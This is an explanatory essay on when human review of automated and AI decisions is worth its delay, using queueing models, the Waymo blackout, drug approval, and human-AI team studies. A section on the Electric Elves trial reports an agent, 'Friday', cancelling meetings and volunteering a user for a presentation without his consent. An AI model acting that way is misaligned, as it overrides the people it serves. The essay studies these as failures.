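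Several critics blamed Waymo's planning more than its software. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo replied that it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

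The delay clearly did harm, but it's unclear whether the checks did more harm than good over the whole time they were in use. Waymo's filing omits the number of requests and how often an operator told a car not to go, so the public can't compare the collisions the checks may have prevented with the ambulance they delayed.

Driverless cars also make the opposite error and keep driving when they should stop. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of the company's cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in the rest of the country too. In the reasons Paoletto reports, the regulator did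 not link these incidents to the changes to the confirmation checks.

### How a queue behaves near its limit

Queues can grow long even without a blackout. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles an average of μ cases an hour, and cases arrive at random at an average of λ an hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time a case spends in the system, including both the wait and the review itself, is

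1 / (μ − λ) hours.

Suppose the reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, so that an average review takes five minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.7 | 97.5% | 200 minutes | 39 |

Between the first row and the last, arrivals rise by 30 per cent and the time in the system rises tenfold, because cases arrive unevenly and a reviewer cannot save idle time for busy spells. With 9 arrivals an hour, she can reduce a backlog by three cases an hour. With 11.7 arrivals, she can reduce it by only 0.3, so the same backlog takes ten times as long to clear and the next busy spell often begins before she has finished.

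When a reviewer goes from being busy 92 per cent of the time to 97.5 per cent, the delay more than triples. A manager who watches only how busy the reviewer is may see no warning, because the change looks like a small gain in efficiency.

The time also depends on how much the reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check the output of AI systems. The average wait before a review starts is the product of three terms:

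[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much reviews vary in length (their variance divided by the square of their average). In the simple model, many reviews are short and a few are long, in a pattern that makes c² equal 1. With 11 arrivals an hour, the formula gives 11 × 1 × 5 = 55 minutes of waiting, and the review brings the total to 60. If every review took exactly five minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

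Variation in task times can cancel out the benefit of faster work. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes one hour by hand. With an AI draft it takes 0.85 hours on average, but the time varies much more because errors the reviewer misses sometimes require long repairs later. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, which is close to the manual team's limit. The figures are illustrative, but they show why an office that reports only its average handling time can miss a growing queue.

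All of these formulas rest on assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- The reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue is.
- No case leaves the queue before its review.
- The system has run long enough to settle down. A reviewer who starts the day with nothing waiting and gets 11.7 cases an hour won't reach the 200-minute average in one shift.

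The simple model also has only one reviewer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a team that shares one queue. The team's speed rises with the number of cases until everyone is busy, then stays constant. Waits are shorter than with a single reviewer who is equally busy, because a new case has to wait only if every reviewer on the team is occupied. But waits still climb in the same way when the arrival rate approaches the team's maximum speed.

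### What happens above capacity

If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts, so there is no stable average wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing the review of AI output, calculates the backlog at the end of a period by adding the new work to the old backlog and subtracting the reviewers' capacity, with a minimum of zero.

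Suppose 20 cases an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 12. Her backlog grows by eight cases an hour and reaches 24 after three hours. A case that arrives then waits about two hours longer than usual. When arrivals return to 9 an hour, she can reduce the backlog by only three cases an hour, so clearing it takes another eight hours. The three-hour surge therefore leaves her with a backlog for eleven hours.

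Her recovery time depends on how much spare capacity she has on an ordinary day. If arrivals returned to 11 an hour instead of 9, she would gain only one case an hour and need 24 hours to clear the same backlog of 24 cases. An office that cuts its staff to match normal demand saves money but takes a very long time to recover from a bad day.

Reviewers with a long queue may also start to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, since every extra minute on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. In their model, the reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one example, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent when risky drafts become more common, so a draft with a 25 per cent chance of containing an error is no longer checked. People would then wait longer and get a weaker check. This is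 a prediction from a model, not an observation of real reviewers, but it doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or tired.

### Why emergencies break the model

On an ordinary day, it is reasonable to assume that driverless cars' requests for human help arrive independently. A delivery van blocking a taxi in Phoenix is unrelated to a confusing set of traffic cones in Los Angeles. When one team handles many unrelated requests, the busy and quiet moments of individual cars largely cancel out.

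A fleet of 800 driverless taxis that each request help once every eight hours on average would make about 100 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the total will exceed 130 in fewer than one hour in 500, so having staff for 130 would seem safe. But if a blackout makes every car request help once every half hour, the team will face 1,600 requests an hour. Years of ordinary data would have given no hint of this surge, because the requests now share a single cause instead of arising independently.

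*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every car drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But if an emergency left 147,000 vehicles needing a remote driver at the same moment, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a study of how many people a remote support centre needs, describes two mathematical models of arrivals that come in clusters. In a Cox process, an outside event raises the rate of arrivals. In a Hawkes process, each arrival makes further arrivals more likely for a while.

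The blackout probably involved both. The dark traffic lights were the outside event, and the stalled cars then made matters worse for other cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of Waymo's taxis were blocking one another. A car stuck behind a stalled car may need help too, so a slow answer to one request can create the next. Smith also suspected, though he called it speculation, that Waymo sorted and assigned its requests badly, which could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of operators would explain.

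Similar surges can happen wherever many cases share a cause. A software update can make a fraud filter flag thousands of normal payments in one morning, and a flood can send a whole district's claims to the same few caseworkers.

### The share of cases sent to people

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. In a system that decides most cases itself, the average delay depends much more on how many cases it defers than on how fast the software runs. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives the average time as L + dW, where L is the time every case spends in the software, d is the fraction of cases deferred, and W is the additional time those cases wait for a person.

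Guda and colleagues give the example of a lender that used AI agents to check the identity of people applying for credit. A case typically took two to three days before the change. Afterwards, the agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, and human reviewers finished the rest within a week. The paper presents the formula as an illustration and doesn't fit it to measured times. If the software takes one hour and a human review adds 120, sending one case in five to a person makes the average 25 hours. Doubling the software's speed would cut that average by half an hour, while sending only one case in ten to a person would cut it by 12 hours.

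The real reduction in delay would probably be larger, because deferring fewer cases also shortens the queue, which lowers W. Suppose a program handles 55 cases an hour and defers 20 per cent of them to the earlier reviewer, who can handle 12 an hour. She receives 11 an hour and each is delayed 60 minutes, so the average delay over all 55 cases is 12 minutes. If the program defers only 15 per cent, which is a quarter fewer cases, she receives 8.25 an hour, each is delayed 16 minutes, and the average delay falls by four fifths to 2.4 minutes.

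An average can hide long waits for some people, though. Most of the lender's applicants got a much faster answer than before, but someone in the remaining fifth might wait a week, compared with the two or three days the old process typically took.

### More staff, better order or fewer requests

Adding staff helps most when a queue is near its limit. If 11 cases arrive each hour, raising capacity from 12 to 15 cases an hour cuts the average time in the system from 60 minutes to 15. During a surge, when extra staff start matters as much as how many there are. In the example with 20 arrivals an hour, if a second, equally fast reviewer joins after one hour, she finds eight extra cases waiting, and the two reviewers clear them by the time the surge ends. If she joins after three hours, she finds 24.

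Keeping enough people on duty for the worst hour is expensive, since most would be idle on other days. It would also undo much of the advantage of remote support. Daw and colleagues found that a support centre needs far fewer people than a system with a safety driver in every car, but one operator can serve many cars only while few of them need help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo told the city that it can add operators as demand rises, but couldn't say how many it had added for surges. In December it decided to suspend the service less than an hour after requests rose, which left little time to call anyone in.

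Triage, which means dealing with the most urgent cases first, can prevent more harm without adding operator time. For example, an operator can free a car that is blocking an ambulance before one stopped at the kerb. The best order for stalled cars isn't always obvious, since one car may have to move before the three behind it can. Triage also doesn't reduce the total work, so less urgent cases wait longer, and in a long surge some may never reach the front of the queue.

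*Flow-by-Flow* suggests fixing a limit on review time, such as 100 hours a week, and using automatic rules to decide which submissions enter the queue. The institution must then decide openly what it won't review, instead of rushing every check. Submissions above a person's allowance go through a separate identity check. The paper acknowledges that a second queue will form there if too many people use it. Hospitals and welfare offices that divert cases to another desk face the same problem.

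Reducing the number of requests helps most when a surge has a single cause, because the requests are then similar. During the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of cars sent operators requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can now mark the whole affected region, so one decision replaces many separate confirmations. Suspending the service early, as Koopman recommended, would also have reduced the requests. The first lights had failed five hours before the surge, so there was time to do either.

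A single decision for a whole region can also repeat the same mistake across it. If the cars cross every dark junction less cautiously, some may make mistakes where a police officer is directing traffic by hand, and nobody may be there to correct them. Reducing requests for human review requires evidence that the cars usually decide correctly without help. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, because operators had confirmed some of them.

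Another approach is to ask for help earlier. In look-ahead assistance, which Daw and colleagues analyse, a car approaching a difficult spot sends its situation to the support centre, where a computer simulates several ways events could unfold. Different people give instructions for each scenario, and the car receives their answers before it needs them. This could remove the wait on an ordinary day, but each request occupies several people at once, and Daw and colleagues found that such batches have a "pronounced effect" on how a support centre performs. In a blackout, the extra work could fill the queue even sooner.

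## When does waiting for a person cost more than it saves?

The length of the queue determines how long a case waits for a reviewer. The wait is worthwhile if the reviewer's answer prevents more harm than builds up during the wait.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It gives each option an expected cost, meaning its average cost per case over many cases:

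expected cost = (chance of a real problem × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance of no problem × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

A miss is a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. The criterion can also be used to compare a system that acts alone with the same system under human review. The quality gap is the difference between their expected losses.

Suppose software monitors the pumps in a factory and can shut one down. One reading in a hundred comes from a failing pump. A missed failure causes 1,000 units of harm, and a needless shutdown causes 10. If an engineer reviews every reading before the software acts, both kinds of error become less common.

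| | Software alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 1% |
| Expected cost of misses per reading | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Expected cost of false alarms per reading | 0.396 | 0.099 |
| Total | 0.896 | 0.499 |

Review saves 0.397 per reading. Three quarters of that comes from fewer false alarms, even though a miss costs a hundred times as much, because 99 of every 100 readings come from healthy pumps.

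Each minute the engineer takes to decide adds 10 to the harm if the pump is failing and nothing if it is healthy. Only one reading in a hundred comes from a failing pump, so each minute of delay adds an average of 0.10 per reading. The break-even delay is therefore 0.397 / 0.10, or just under 4 minutes. The same corrections reduce total harm if the engineer takes three minutes but increase it if the engineer takes five.

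In general,

break-even delay = quality gap / (chance of a real problem × cost per minute in a real case).

The chance of a real problem affects both parts of this fraction. The next table keeps the error rates and costs from the example and varies only how often pumps fail.

| Readings from failing pumps | Quality gap per reading | Delay cost per minute per reading | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
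| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.01 | 31 minutes |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.3 minutes |

Reviewers can take longer when real problems are rare, because the delay does little harm and the review mostly prevents action on false alarms. An engineer who reviews pump alarms fast enough on an ordinary day may therefore be too slow in an emergency, when many pumps really are failing, even if no queue forms.

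The engineer's time costs money too. If each check costs 0.20, the break-even delay falls to about two minutes. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for AI agents that includes this kind of cost. It adds up a small cost for each decision an agent makes alone, a larger one for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. It has no penalty for people's errors and no separate term for waiting, so it suits an office where reviewers are nearly always right and nothing gets worse while the work waits. In the pump example, it would make review look better than it is.

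### When the reply time is uncertain

Very different patterns of delay can have the same average. Suppose nine in ten of the engineer's replies take one minute and the tenth takes thirty, perhaps because she is at lunch. The average delay is 3.9 minutes, so review saves almost nothing, because the 0.39 lost through delay nearly cancels the 0.397 gained from better decisions.

If the software acts alone after two minutes without a reply, the average delay falls to 1.1 minutes and the loss from delay falls to 0.11. The factory keeps nine tenths of the benefit of review, or 0.357, so the net benefit rises from 0.007 to about 0.25. This assumes that the cases with slow replies aren't unusually difficult.

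*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a general model of how a system and a person can hand control back and forth. In the model, a decision's value is its expected quality minus the loss from waiting for it. Quality depends on how likely the decision is to be right and how much harm it does if it is wrong. Because it is uncertain when or whether the person will reply, the model averages over the possible reply times.

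| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act alone | Quality of the system's decision, with no waiting |
| Ask and wait | Quality of the person's decision minus the waiting cost, averaged over all reply times |
| Ask with a time limit | The same average for replies within the limit; otherwise, the quality of the system's decision minus the waiting cost up to the limit |
| Buy time | As with a time limit, but the system also pays a fixed cost to postpone the deadline, so that further waiting does less harm |

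If an automated office assistant doesn't know whether its user is coming to a meeting, it could tell the other attendees that the meeting will start 15 minutes late, to give the user more time to reply. That annoys them, but less than sitting in the meeting room for 15 minutes while the assistant waits for an answer.

### How long to wait

To find the best time limit, compare waiting a moment longer with acting now. Suppose replies arrive at a constant rate of r per minute, the person's decision is worth G more than the system's, and waiting currently costs c per minute. If the system waits for another short interval of dt minutes, the chance of a reply is r × dt, so the expected gain is r × G × dt. The expected cost is c × dt. The system should therefore keep waiting as long as

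r × G > c

and act alone once the cost per minute exceeds r × G. Here G is the quality gap for a single decision. Costs from earlier minutes don't enter the comparison, because the system can't recover them.

For example, if the average reply takes 5 minutes, r is 1/5 per minute. With a gap of 100, each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 20. If waiting causes harm at a rate of 2t per minute after t minutes, that rate reaches 20 at t = 10, so the system should stop waiting after 10 minutes.

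The next table shows what different limits achieve in this example.

| Time limit | Chance of a reply in time | Gain from better decisions | Expected waiting cost | Net gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 33.0 | 3.1 | 29.9 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 63.2 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 86.5 | 29.7 | 56.8 |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 95.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

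A badly chosen limit on waiting can fail to help or do harm. A five-minute limit does no better here than waiting indefinitely, and a two-minute limit does much worse, because the system stops waiting for replies that would have been worth the delay. Stopping a few minutes later than the best time adds little harm.

The rule assumes that the harm per minute of delay never falls. If it rises and then falls, as it might when a rush hour ends, the system may do better to wait through the worst period.

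A time limit doesn't help if the reply rate and the harm per minute of delay both stay constant. After half an hour of silence, the expected remaining wait is still 5 minutes, each of those minutes does the same harm, and the reply is still worth as much. So if asking was right at the start, waiting is still right. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result and note that waiting indefinitely can be the best strategy even when the total harm from waiting may become high.

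In practice, the reply rate rarely stays constant, because silence is evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the person has left for the day, and that otherwise she replies in 5 minutes on average. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that she has left is 45 per cent. If the gap is 100 and each minute of waiting adds 15 in harm, the system should ask her but give up after about five and a half minutes.

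The system can also postpone the deadline. Suppose it does this at the ten-minute limit in the earlier example, and the cost per minute drops to zero and then rises as before. Asking for another ten minutes is now worth 56.8 more than acting alone, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But ten minutes later the same calculation would justify another postponement, and then another. The series ends only if each postponement costs more than the last. Scerri and colleagues think this is true of meetings, because people find each delay more annoying.

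### The office-assistant trial

Scerri and colleagues developed their model after simpler rules had failed in their workplace, a research institute at the University of Southern California. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each user a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and helped find presenters. Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask the user first.

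In early tests, a Friday that had learned to ask waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues arrived for meetings and wasted their time while Friday waited to hear from its user. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit forced it to choose.
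- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had generalised too much from a few examples, and it acted when the limit ran out.
- Tambe's Friday also wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues blame this on overgeneralising and don't mention the time limit.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

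In the model, the best time limit depends on how quickly the user is likely to reply, which is why a fixed five-minute limit worked badly. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Slower replies can call for a shorter limit, because the chance of a reply in any given minute is much lower. With a gap of 100 and a waiting cost of 2t per minute, the system should wait 10 minutes for someone at a workstation but only 50 seconds for someone on a handheld.

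The limit also didn't depend on what was at stake. According to Scerri and colleagues, a five-minute limit works well when Friday's decision is about as good as its user's, but very badly when the user's is ten times better. Cancelling a weekly meeting by mistake does more harm than postponing it by 15 minutes, so Friday should have postponed the meeting to give its user more time to respond.

The researchers replaced the fixed rules with software that planned several steps ahead, using estimates of reply times, decision quality and the costs of waiting and rescheduling. They report that it made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months, but they were judging their own system in their own office. The earlier failures are anecdotes, so they show what can go wrong with a fixed limit but not how often it does.

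Friday had one user to ask, but a person may receive questions about many tasks at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation. It assigns a penalty to each period a task remains unfinished, with larger penalties for urgent tasks. It also penalizes each question for interrupting the person and each answer for the time it takes. If an agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, the question incurs only the interruption penalty. An agent can therefore ask early if that penalty is small, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself.

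### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A time limit matters only if the system asks a person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding whether it should, using the example of LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It went ahead if the probability was high, asked if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

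The costs of the possible outcomes determine where the boundaries lie. Suppose a leak detector in a house can shut off the water, phone the owner or do nothing, with these costs:

| | There is a leak | There is no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off the water | 0 | 10 |
| Phone the owner | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |

In this example, a system that suspects a leak can shut off the water, phone the owner or do nothing. Ignoring a real leak or shutting off the water needlessly causes 10 units of harm. Phoning causes 2 units if there is a leak, because water escapes before the owner answers, and 1 unit if there is no leak, because the call is a nuisance. The example assumes that the owner always answers correctly. If the probability of a leak is p, the expected harm is 2p + (1 − p) for phoning, 10(1 − p) for shutting off the water, and 10p for doing nothing. Doing nothing has the lowest expected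 harm when p is below 11 per cent, shutting off the water when p is above 82 per cent, and phoning when p is in between.

A slower owner narrows the range in which the detector should phone. If the damage during the call rises from 2 to 5, the detector should phone only between 17 and 64 per cent. If it rises to 9, the two boundaries meet at 50 per cent and phoning is never better than both alternatives, even though the owner is always right.

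How sure a system should be before it acts also depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should require stronger evidence. It should act on weaker evidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

LookOut also had time limits. It waited longer for an answer when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help. If no answer came, it apologised and disappeared without acting. That default is safe when the worst result is that people have to open their own calendar. Friday instead acted by default, and a wrong action could cancel a meeting for a whole group.

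### Drug approval as the same problem

A medicines regulator faces the same choice on a much larger scale. It can approve an ineffective drug, exposing patients to side effects without any benefit, or reject an effective one, leaving them without treatment. Patients also have to wait while it gathers evidence to avoid both errors.

Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had something like a veto window of at most 180 days, during which it could block a new drug that the manufacturer hadn't shown to be safe. Congress then removed the time limit and required the FDA to find each new drug safe and effective before anyone could sell it, which amounts to prior approval.

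Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the harm from this change. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. A statistical model based on the earlier years predicted about 41 a year for the later period. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

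The drop in new drugs would have been a benefit if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman checked this using evaluations by the American Medical Association, which cast doubt on the value of 16 of the 80 drugs it had evaluated from 1960–62, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. That suggests some improvement, though chance could explain it. But he estimated that the share of the drugs' benefits lost to waste was about the same before and after the law, and concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the FDA's detailed review.

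Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million in benefits each year, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. His highest estimate of the waste avoided was $139 million, which fell to $56 million if people gradually stopped buying drugs that didn't work. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

This study measured spending wasted on ineffective drugs and left drug safety to a separate study. It also depends on a prediction of how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Companies might have become more cautious even without the law after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The comparison with Britain makes that less likely to explain the whole decline, since British companies had at least as much reason for caution.

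The quality gap should be smaller for generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose effects doctors already know. Yet *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the median generic waited 42 months for approval in 2015. It cites an FDA finding that a generic with no generic competitor sold for only 6 per cent less than the branded drug, but for 48 per cent less when there were two generics. Delaying the second manufacturer can therefore cost patients a lot of money while preventing few medical errors.

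#### How much evidence to require

By convention, a drug trial may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that minimises expected cost for each disease. It was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the conventional limit, but between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

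The difference comes mainly from how much harm each disease does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), an earlier version of the study with the same title, used US data on deaths and disability to rate harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer rated 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of treatment 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it does less harm.

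Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation also includes delay. Each additional patient makes a trial last longer, which postpones an effective drug for everyone with the disease. They assumed that each extra patient per group adds 0.004 per cent of the harm from rejecting an effective drug altogether. On that assumption, the best trial had 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. A different assumption would change these sizes.

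In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, in drug trials. It had published similar guidance for medical devices in 2010, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). But using earlier evidence to judge whether a drug works is different from basing the standard it must meet on the harm that errors and delay would cause. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the first design approach in the draft still limits the chance of passing an ineffective drug. The FDA says its guidance documents generally aren't legally binding.

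### Objections to comparing expected costs

#### Nobody knows the error rates

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion requires error rates for both options and the chance of a real problem. A factory may know none of these, and small errors in estimating them can change the answer. In the pump example, if review lowered the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent instead of 1, the break-even delay would fall from 4 minutes to 2. If the engineer dismissed enough real failures to raise the miss rate to 8 per cent, review would produce no better decisions than the automated system.

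The miss rate is especially hard to measure when problems are rare. The factory would need about 6,700 failing pumps with review and another 6,700 without it to tell a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 4 per cent by the usual statistical standards. At one failure per hundred readings, that means about 670,000 readings in each group.

The error rates can also affect each other. In the example, only about one alarm in five comes from a failing pump, because healthy pumps are much more common. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) warns that when real hazards are rare, a low miss rate brings many false alarms. People may then start to ignore alarms, and an engineer who does will miss more failures than she did in the first week.

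In drug approval, the chance that a new drug works matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed it was 50 per cent. When they raised it to 60 per cent for pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug rose from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent.

Such results are a good reason to distrust any single answer, but the calculation can still show which unknowns matter. Suppose the break-even delay is between 2 and 10 minutes under every plausible assumption. If review takes an hour, the factory can decide without better data. If review takes five minutes, it needs better data, and should first measure how many errors its engineers catch.

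#### Averages are a poor guide to catastrophes

Suppose one reading in 100,000 leads to an explosion that costs 100,000, and review halves that risk. Including this risk adds 0.5 to the quality gap, more than all the other errors together, and raises the break-even delay from 4 minutes to 9. A trial with 10,000 readings would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no explosion, so the factory could easily leave this risk out of the calculation.

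The risk of a rare catastrophe can also be a reason to act without waiting for review, as when a pump could explode while the software waits for the engineer. Peltzman acknowledges that his main analysis is inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. A slow regulator may keep out a drug as harmful as thalidomide, but it may also delay one as beneficial as penicillin. He says his separate analysis of such drugs increases the estimated net cost of the 1962 law.

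Averages are also misleading when one error makes another more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a task shared by people and AI, in which incidents come in bursts. When human control became more expensive, people were in control less of the time, and both incidents and bursts became more common. Yet where one incident strongly raised the risk of another, the average quality of the finished work went up, so judging by final quality alone would have made less human control look like an improvement.

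Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected cost. A cautious designer might choose the option with the least bad worst case, or rule out certain actions altogether and compare expected costs among the rest. Electric Elves allowed the second approach by letting users forbid Friday to take a particular action, whatever its expected cost. That would have been a sensible precaution for a meeting with the division director.

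#### The costs and benefits fall on different people

Adding up harms and benefits can hide who is harmed. Suppose the pump figures describe patients, one in a hundred of whom is seriously ill. With a 4-minute delay, each ill patient loses 40 through delay and gains 10 from the lower miss rate, leaving them 30 worse off on average. Each healthy patient gains 0.30 from fewer false alarms. Across 99 healthy patients, those gains total about 30, so review roughly breaks even overall although it harms the ill patients.

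For the ill patients alone, the break-even delay is 1 minute. A hospital that sets its limit at 4 minutes accepts, perhaps without noticing, serious harm to a few sick people in order to spare many healthy people a minor nuisance. It can avoid this by calculating the break-even delay separately for each group and giving more weight to severe harm.

People also disagree about how bad each error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. They suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others could advise the FDA on how much weight to give each error, while the FDA would still make the decisions. The board could show where these groups disagree, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

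#### Some values have no price

An essay on drug regulation, available from the Cato Institute, argues that the balance of risks and benefits depends on values "which cannot easily be stated or quantified" and that people may disagree about. Human review raises the same difficulty, since part of its purpose may be to respect people's dignity or give them a chance to be heard.

As Horvitz points out, a designer who picks a threshold without putting numbers on such values has still implicitly assumed some. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from the usual 2.5 per cent limit to the values it implies. For a trial with a 90 per cent chance of recognising an effective drug, the limit would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. None of the 25 deadly diseases they studied is that mild.

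An implied cost may not reflect what anyone believes, though. A legislature may require a hearing because it thinks people have a right to one, without weighing the hearing against the delay. It can treat the hearing as fixed and use the calculation only to find the least harmful way to provide it, such as paying at once and holding the hearing later.

Suppose a benefits office requires a person to approve every emergency payment, which delays each one by two days and corrects almost no errors. To defend the rule, the office has to argue that a person's approval is worth two days without money to the people waiting for it.

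## How many errors does a human check catch?

The pump example used invented error rates. Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. To judge whether its own review is worth the delay, an office has to find out how often its reviewers correct a wrong output and how often they overturn a right one.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong outputs she sees and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. The table shows her effect on 1,000 cases from each of three systems.

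| System's accuracy alone | Wrong outputs she corrects | Right outputs she spoils | Net change | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | +85 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −5 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | −41 | 93.9% |

She is equally skilled in every row. A more accurate system gives her fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil, so she improves the weakest system and damages the best one. Review raises accuracy only if

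correction rate / spoiling rate > right outputs / wrong outputs.

Her ratio is 40 / 5, or 8. The ratio must be above 2.3 for the weakest system, above 9 for the middle one and above 49 for the best one.

The table treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 errors she corrects in the middle system's output are missed cancers, and the 45 she introduces only lead to unnecessary second scans, the review is well worth having. If the errors are equally serious, the quality gap is negative and the review does harm even without any delay. The number of times she overrules the system doesn't show whether her review helps, since more than half of the 85 outputs she overturns from the middle system were right.

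### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does under prior approval. Because the experiments used different scales, the meta-analysis expresses differences in performance in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

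On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain over people alone matters to a hospital whose doctors work without AI. A hospital deciding whether doctors should check a system's output has to compare the pair with the system alone, and that result depends on who is better at the task. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the pair did 0.46 better than the person alone.

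Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best when the reviewer is better at the task than the system, and many organisations would hesitate to automate those decisions at all.

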